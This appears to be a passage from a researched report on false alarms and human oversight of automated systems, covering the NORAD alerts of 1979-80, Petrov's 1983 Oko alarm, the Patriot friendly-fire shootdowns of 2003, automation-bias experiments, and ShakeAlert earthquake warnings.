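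The cause of the 1979 alert is less certain than many retellings suggest. After four months of tests, NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that it might have been human error, computer error or both. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who inserted a training tape by mistake. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests before the alert, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alert, it got a separate test facility for $16 million.

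Before that facility was ready, test data passed as real twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar computer processed a simulated target as real on 5 March 1980. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly during a satellite test. NORAD had notified everyone involved in that test 72 hours ahead and opened a voice line between the centres. No forces reacted on either day. Brown had told Carter the previous November that the new rules on connecting the test computer eliminated any chance of a repetition. The rules did not stop test data from entering by other routes, but the advance notice and the voice line helped staff to recognise it.

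### The failed chip of June 1980

The June alerts had a different cause. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer, the device that assembled the messages, began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The position of the 2s and the command post that received them varied at random.

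The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. The numbers disappeared so quickly that nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC's duty officer ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board.

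The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the later stages of the alert. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there called a missile display conference, and soon his screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly hit their targets.

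The staff at every command post believed the data were false, but the duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggers other actions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the warning false, and stayed in the air for several hours. The President's airborne command post had also taxied into position for take-off, having "automatically initiated" its preparations when it received the first warning, according to a fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980). The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

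NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and returned its computers to the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the program failed to block the false messages. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although the fault had first appeared three days earlier and NORAD was trying to repeat it. According to NORAD's timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, the missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false display. SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

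Investigators were fairly confident that the chip was the cause, but replacing zeros with 2s can't produce the figures of 9,000 on 28 May or 6 on 6 June. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

### How the staff knew, and what NORAD changed

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for concluding within minutes that the June data were false: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence for an attack, and the command posts were seeing significantly different numbers.

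NORAD's own warning screen had never shown the false data, because its information came by a route that bypassed the faulty multiplexer. This helped NORAD's officers reject the warning, but it also meant they could not see what the other posts were receiving. The repairs included a display of outgoing messages and a program that checked whether each message still matched the original information. NORAD also replaced the test message, which had been formatted like an attack warning, with an ordinary communications test, so a fault in it could no longer look like a count of missiles. GAO reported that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings.

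Some measures gave people a better chance to check warnings. The command centres opened continuous voice circuits to identify false displays quickly. SAC's duty officer had previously had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data under most conditions, and SAC would wait for NORAD to report medium or high confidence in its warning, or for data directly from the sensors.

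These changes dealt with known faults. Hart and Goldwater expected more false alerts, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) confirmed that false events had not stopped.

### Whether people made the system work

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June because people correctly judged the data to be false and prevented any irrevocable reaction. The events support much of this. In both November and June, staff doubted the warnings within a few minutes, no conference reached the President, and SAC's measures were easy to reverse. The senators also stressed that many steps, all controlled by senior leaders, lay between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack.

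Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, defended even the engine starts. SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but it now kept them on the ground, so it had to prepare them for take-off on any warning, however doubtful, or risk losing them. A low threshold is reasonable here because starting an engine unnecessarily does little harm and failing to start it could mean losing the aircraft, but the same threshold would be reckless for an action that nobody could undo.

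But human judgement played a smaller part than this defence implies. SAC's duty officer had orders to react to any indication, so he sent the crews out even though NORAD saw no launches, as a program with a single rule would have done. The Pentagon's duty officer had more freedom, but the only way he found to end the incident on 3 June was to call a conference, which led to another aircraft taking off. Brown wrote that the appropriate people recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. The alert lasted another half-hour, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

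The senators noted "an air of confusion" after the staff had decided that the June data were false, and wondered whether they could have handled a real attack that followed false data. Checklists would help under pressure, but perhaps no checklist could cover every case. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

The alerts of 1979 and 1980 show that the staff were good at rejecting false alarms, but they include no real attack from which to estimate how often the staff would miss one. An officer who answered "no attack" every time, without looking at a screen, would have been right in all 3,850 display conferences. Research on vigilance gives some reason for concern, because people who rarely see a signal become less willing to report one. On 3 October 1979, the duty officer did not strictly follow procedure and was right, but in a real attack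 the same caution would have used up most of the time the President had to decide.

Sagan argued that the alerts came at relatively favourable moments, and that the same errors might have led to worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He thought officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes because they were reluctant to examine how they had organised the system. In 1979, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had already complained that such alerts were not rare and that people were complacent about handling them.

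Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the officers who judged whether an attack was under way separate from those who would respond to it. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged measures that would let the United States absorb even a very large attack and respond when the President chose, instead of "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Better sensors or better-trained officers would not remove the pressure to decide within minutes, but a policy of waiting would make a false warning much less dangerous.

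### Petrov and the Oko alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a false alarm without the evidence that had helped the Americans. He was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the Oko warning satellites, when the computers reported one American missile, and later four more. Petrov judged the reports false. Accounts differ on whether he then told his superiors about the alarm.

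He later gave several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had also found nothing after several minutes, although this was weak evidence against an attack because the radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Investigators traced the alarm to a rare alignment of the satellites with sunlight reflected from high clouds. The Soviet military later corrected the problem by checking the reports against a satellite in a different orbit.

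The American alerts and the Oko alarm left their watchers with different clues:

| Clue | 9 November 1979 | 3 and 6 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors showed no launch | Yes | Yes | No, the satellites reported launches and radar could not yet check them |
| The numbers made no sense as an attack | No, the data simulated a mass attack | Yes | Yes, there were only five missiles |
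| Command posts saw different numbers | No, the same data went to all of them | Yes | Not a reason Petrov gave |

Petrov's main argument was that a real war would begin with a massive strike. That argument would have failed on 9 November 1979, when the American screens showed such a strike. The Americans avoided a mistake that day because the sensors that should have seen the missiles detected nothing. Petrov could not yet rely on such a check, so he depended heavily on his assumptions about American strategy. He was right that the alarm was false, but by the same reasoning he would have dismissed a real attack that opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders.

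### Which clues software could have used

An agent at SAC or the Pentagon could easily have compared NORAD's missile count with the direct feeds from the satellites and PAVE PAWS. It could have withheld the alarm if the count was high but the feeds were working and showed no missiles. SAC's duty officer received much the same instruction after June. The agent would also need to know that the sensors were working, since a failed satellite reports no launches either. In November, Brown specifically noted that the satellites and their links were operating normally.

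Software could also have detected disagreement between the posts, but only if they shared what they were displaying. In June, NORAD's computers had no record of what the multiplexer was sending out, and an agent at SAC that read only NORAD's messages would have had no more information than the false display gave. Agreement between the posts, like agreement between SRI's assistants, would have been weak evidence that they were right. On 9 November, one source fed all the posts, so a single fault misled them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

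Judging whether the numbers made sense would have been harder. A programmer could write a rule to question a jump from 2 missiles to 200 in 18 seconds, or 220 impacts with no reported explosions, but would have to think of such absurdities beforehand, whereas a person can recognise one on sight. A simulated attack would defeat such rules most easily, because its writers try to make the sequence realistic. An agent tuned on NORAD's exercises might well have rated the November data as more credible than data from a real attack that differed from the exercises.

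The agent would also need information from outside the warning data. On 6 June, the most useful fact was that NORAD engineers were trying to reproduce a known fault. SAC's procedures did not use it, and software could have used it only if somebody had supplied it.

After 3 June, NORAD installed a small program to check automatically for a fault its engineers had just seen. The program missed the fault the next time it occurred.

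### If each alert had triggered the next step

If software had replaced the display conferences and automatically raised every possible threat they considered to a threat assessment, there would have been 147 assessments in 18 months, about one every four days. Each would have started measures to protect the forces, sometimes including aircraft launches. If software had instead replaced the threat assessments and automatically raised each alert to a missile attack conference, the President would have joined four between October 1979 and June 1980.

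On 3 June, the whole chain could have run in the first minute or two. A short delay would have filtered out the six-second display of 28 May, but the 3 June fault kept recurring with different missile counts. Bombers and command aircraft might have been in the air while the President looked at a count of 200 incoming missiles. The chain would still have stopped before a launch, because that decision was the President's. But he would have had only minutes to decide, without hearing the officers' doubts.

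A rule requiring the sensors to confirm NORAD's count would have stopped the November and June alerts at the first step. Requiring confirmation from both a satellite and a radar would probably have stopped the October alert too, since an old rocket body has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Even that rule might not have stopped the alert of 15 March 1980, when the sensors were right about the launches. Independent confirmation can establish that a missile exists, but not where an ambiguous track will end or what the country that fired it intends. The staff resolved the March alert by watching for five minutes until the missiles came down in Kamchatka.

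Automatic steps on one side could also have provoked a response from the other. After the November alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might raise their own alert, starting a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

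## Patriot in 2003: when the watch system may also fire

NORAD's false alerts sent crews to their aircraft, but several people still had to act before anyone could fire a weapon. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system leaves out most of those steps. The computer that classifies an object on the radar can also launch a missile at it, and the crew may have only a minute to veto the launch. In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft.

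### How a battery watches and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to engage. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". The software classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal.

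The software identifies an object largely by how it flies, but it also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a radio challenge, and a device on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A correct answer identifies the aircraft as friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence because the object could be an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken device.

The crew's next step depends on the operating mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

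Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the tracks are more ambiguous. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they handle clear cases well but unusual ones unreliably. He also objects that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where the crew can influence an engagement.

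When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct by hand. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and began to rely on the automatic mode without good reason.

In the same war, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that a timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they wrongly doubted that anyone keeping continuous watch would run the computer for long without restarting it.

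### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American personnel.

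The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent and its failure to answer an IFF challenge both matched them.

The battery could send challenges in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The crew could follow the procedures for flying with a broken IFF only if they knew it was broken. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. A complete power failure might have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 too, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

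Poor communications may have kept the battery from getting those codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The crew therefore had a limited picture of the airspace. The board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

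The operators had about one minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor and fired at a range of 25 km. Their installation had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which would have given them little reason to doubt it. The Ministry of Defence summary adds that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on how to identify false alarms. They complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

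The missing IFF reply also made the classification look better supported than it was. The software treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. The most obvious way for the crew to check the classification was to challenge the track again, but the same fault in the aircraft would prevent a reply, so a second silence would add no new evidence.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Ding writes that the missile destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only an attack on a radar. Nobody was hurt. Neither account gives the software's classification of the F-16, the state of its IFF, the battery's links to other units or the time available. Ding reports that pilots were already afraid of flying near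 Patriots because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often. A system can therefore provoke an attack through its tracking alone, before anybody decides whether to launch.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

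On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when neighbouring Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

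In Hawley's account, the software never targeted the F/A-18, so a working IFF on the aircraft might not have prevented the launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, implies instead that the software classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews. Neither source reports whether the aircraft's IFF was working or how many seconds were available.

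Here the link to headquarters was working, and it carried the order that caused the launch. The standby rule had added a human decision, but the person making it either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

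### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot performed very well against the Iraqi ballistic missiles it was there to stop. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or casualties.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. About 60 Patriot units were watching, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The Board points out that with that many observations, even a very low probability of error could produce a shootdown.

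Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements (82%) were of real missiles. A network administrator would be very happy with that share of correct alerts, but it is poor when each false alarm can kill a crew. The share also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, more than 99% of its engagements would have been correct, but just as many friendly airmen would have died.

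The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It also criticised Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### Crews who had learned to trust the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had given its crews a job that people do badly and then prepared them poorly for it.

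Automation had reduced the crews' hands-on practice, which made them slower to notice an abnormal situation and take control. Long periods of correct operation encouraged them to think the system was always right. Training relied on rote drills, so they learned to follow procedures but got little practice in questioning them. After 1991 the Army had also shortened the training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley concludes that a system supervised by an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the crew has the power to stop it. Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement similar to the one in the Pentagon's current Directive 3000.09, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, someone sitting at the console could be enough to satisfy the requirement.

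Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 working paper. He says a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley is describing his own foresight, but other evidence supports his diagnosis. Both the British board and the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

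Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time or information. Ding puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought software from its contractor, Raytheon. The Army fixed the requirements at the start and left testing with operators until late in development, when major changes were too expensive. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

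Hawley makes much the same criticism of the Army's procurement, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision. The disagreement is mainly about how much a better crew could have achieved. If the Patriot crew had waited, it probably would not have shot down the Tornado, which supports Hawley. But a crew needs a reason to wait when its display shows a missile coming straight at it, and this crew lacked the communications that might have provided one.

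### When approval takes too long

If the missile is real, the crew may lose their radar or their lives by waiting. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, a crew that approves every shot has only three seconds for each. Hawley accepts that defending against such a saturation attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators can trust it too little as well as too much.

The Air Force responded to the F/A-18's loss by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. There were no more missiles to engage, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

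People also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct output. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Ding places more blame on Aegis itself, because its displays made important information hard to read. Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved the airliner, because people made the decision to fire.

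### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is difficult to measure in combat, so researchers have tested it with simpler tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds. They had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden.

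After most answers, participants received advice and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

Participants switched 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the people who knew least about AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds and when they believed the adviser was well tested. Those who had done well during practice switched less.

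Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, since it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. They also answered before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait started from a symbol that already labelled the Tornado a missile.

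Bad advice was also common in the experiment, whereas a good watch system is seldom wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. For both reasons, the experiment may well understate the problem for a real crew.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

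| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in which people followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, while the comparison group switched at almost the same rate either way. This lends some support to Hawley's view that people can learn when to trust a system. It is weaker evidence that military training caused the difference, because the cadets may have differed in other ways and the two surveys were three years apart.

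The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the public's total of 1,592 trials is close to the number the design would produce for all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). If the total includes all those rounds, many of the trials counted as rejections came from people who had already given the correct answer and kept it.

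The cadet study also could not test omission errors, in which people fail to act because the software gives no alert. Those errors matter a great deal on a continuous watch, where a supervisor may have no other sign of a threat.

### What a supervisor can catch

A supervisor on the loop can stop a mistaken launch if they have enough time and a reason to doubt the software. That reason has to come from outside the software's classification. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could telephone NORAD and check sensors that showed no launch. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a relayed radio link and an IFF check that had already failed. A wider view of the airspace might have shown them a friendly aircraft on its way home. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, which would make such an aircraft easier to recognise.

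A ghost track is harder to catch, because the crew has only seconds to establish that nothing is there. A radar elsewhere or a launch-detection satellite could help if its data arrived in time, but the Board found that the links between air-defence systems were far from good enough to share and match tracks routinely. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have been enough either, because the batteries were already in that mode when one of them shot down the F/A-18.

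Supervisors have almost no chance of preventing some mistakes. On 2 April, the tactical director did not know about a misunderstanding over the controls, and so could not correct it. During a saturation attack, nobody could check every track. And a veto cannot prevent a failure to fire, like the one at Dhahran.

### What changed in Patriot

Hawley thinks the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. The Army added more oversight of decisions to engage, and its training now includes incidents like those in Iraq and teaches crews how to question a classification. Ding reports that the military also upgraded the software and adjusted the displays and controls. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every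 type of IFF failure.

But in 2017, Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. The Air Force still controlled the authority to fire. In tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur, especially when operators met a situation they had not trained for. Those tests suggest that rehearsing known failures did not prepare crews well for new ones, though crews may have improved since then.

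### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Patriot is being discussed again because the Pentagon wants to expand its use of autonomous weapons quickly. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the command's start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass.

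A week after Hegseth announced the autonomy command, Tucker (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that it would not be starting from scratch. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), published before the announcement, listed Patriot among the weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. ARI wants the military to certify autonomous weapons before it awards contracts, so that officials and Congress can see where a system is likely to fail. Ding's account of Patriot supports such early scrutiny. Congress's auditors had found that the Army went ahead with production of an earlier version even though tests had identified major problems.

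The new command's approved mission includes a goal to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The experience with Patriot applies only partly to such weapons. Patriot needs its automatic mode because a person can't direct every shot against fast ballistic missiles. A drone looking for a target can often wait or turn back, so the need for speed is a weaker reason to let it attack without approval. But one person supervising many drones may have as little time for each decision as the crew in Kuwait had with 50 tracks on the screen.

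## Earthquake warnings sent to phones with no human check

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to stop a launch. Many earthquake warnings would be useless after a minute, so the organisations that send them let software do everything from detecting the earthquake to sounding the alarm on a phone, with no human involved. But the software usually only sends a message advising people to get under a table.

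### Why nobody can approve the warning

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at roughly 6 km a second and do little damage. S-waves, which cause most of the destructive shaking, travel at about 3.5 km a second. Internet and radio signals are far faster than either, so when sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves, software can warn more distant places before the S-waves arrive.

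If the software issues an alert five seconds after an earthquake starts and phones receive it two seconds later, a town 100 km away gets about 22 seconds of warning, because the S-waves take about 29 seconds to reach it. A town 20 km away is already shaking when the alert arrives. If an officer spent 20 seconds checking the data first, the distant town would have only about two seconds of warning. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on.

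### How ShakeAlert works

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert with several universities. The system began sending public alerts across California in October 2019 and later added Oregon and Washington. About 1,400 seismic stations supply its data.

A program called EPIC detects the earthquake first. It needs P-waves from at least four stations, and where stations are close together it usually produces an alert four to six seconds after the earthquake begins. EPIC uses only the first four or five seconds of P-waves from each station, which is too little to measure a very large earthquake, so USGS capped its estimates at magnitude 7.5. A second program, FinDer, uses the strongest shaking recorded so far to estimate the current length of the rupture. A third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, and contributes only when its estimate reaches magnitude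 7. ShakeAlert then combines the estimates and predicts the shaking in each area.

Magnitude measures an earthquake's size, and intensity measures how strongly the ground shakes at a given place. On the Modified Mercalli scale, intensity 3 is weak, 4 light, 5 moderate, 6 strong and 8 severe. Partners licensed by USGS deliver the alerts, and each type of alert has its own threshold. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists the thresholds for the state's MyShake app and for Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal system that also carries notices of abducted children. McGuire and colleagues list the thresholds for Google's alerts.

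| Alert | Minimum magnitude | Minimum predicted intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alert | 5.0 | 4 (light) |
| MyShake | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | 5 (moderate) |

Partners can also connect machinery to the alerts, for example to slow a train.

The earliest estimate gives people the most time, but it is also the least reliable. In August 2026, a laboratory in Chengdu sent a magnitude 7.7 alert for a magnitude 4.7 earthquake in Sichuan. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the laboratory's successive estimates: 7.7 after five seconds, 6.4 after six and 3.7 after seven. Waiting two more seconds would have spared many users a fright, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake it would have given everyone two seconds less warning.

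ShakeAlert's designers chose a compromise called the Alert Pause. For five seconds after the first alert, the system warns only people within 100 km of the earthquake, using an early estimate because they can't wait for a more accurate one. Alerts to people farther away use the revised estimate. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4, but it fell to 5.5 during the pause, so Sacramento did not receive an unnecessary emergency alert.

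### ShakeAlert's record

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviews the system's first four years of public operation. Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert recorded 95 events at or above magnitude 4.5, and 94 of them were real earthquakes. An event counts as false if no earthquake in the official catalogue matches it within 100 km and 30 seconds. Seven events met that definition, but six were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place, mostly at the edges of the sensor network.

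That is an excellent result for a detector of rare events, and far better than the results of the intrusion detectors Axelsson examined. Misses were more common. Lux and colleagues count three earthquakes that the system located very badly and four for which it produced no solution. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 12 misses in the same period, because it also includes five whose magnitude the system underestimated. The report also found that Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking started.

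Detecting an earthquake is also easier than warning the people in most danger. McGuire and colleagues describe the system's first major test, in July 2019, when two earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest, California. In the first, of magnitude 6.4, places with strong shaking would have had no significant warning. In the second, of magnitude 7.1, about 25 to 30% of places with strong shaking could have had a usable warning, but no recorded site with worse shaking could have had one, even with instant delivery. USGS then rebuilt much of the software. In a magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale in 2022, places with severe shaking had 0 to 12 seconds of warning.

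### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The warning went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and phone operating systems, and reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away.

USGS (2026) published preliminary findings on the cause in January. ShakeAlert had received false signals from five stations. Three of the signals came from a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, the fourth from a broken seismometer, and the fifth from ordinary noise in a town. Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that a faulty power system at one station had also played a part. A scientist who works on ShakeAlert told Graff that the software should have discarded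 the bad data.

The communications fault was a common-cause failure, which greatly weakens a rule that four stations must agree. Suppose each station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false signal in a given few seconds. If the stations fail independently, four particular stations would all be wrong together about once in a trillion such periods. If a broken link also corrupts three of them at once in one period in a thousand, all four would be wrong about once in a million.

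The Alert Pause didn't help either, because it catches estimates that fall as better data arrive, and this estimate never changed. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) lists the first, highest and last estimates as magnitude 5.9.

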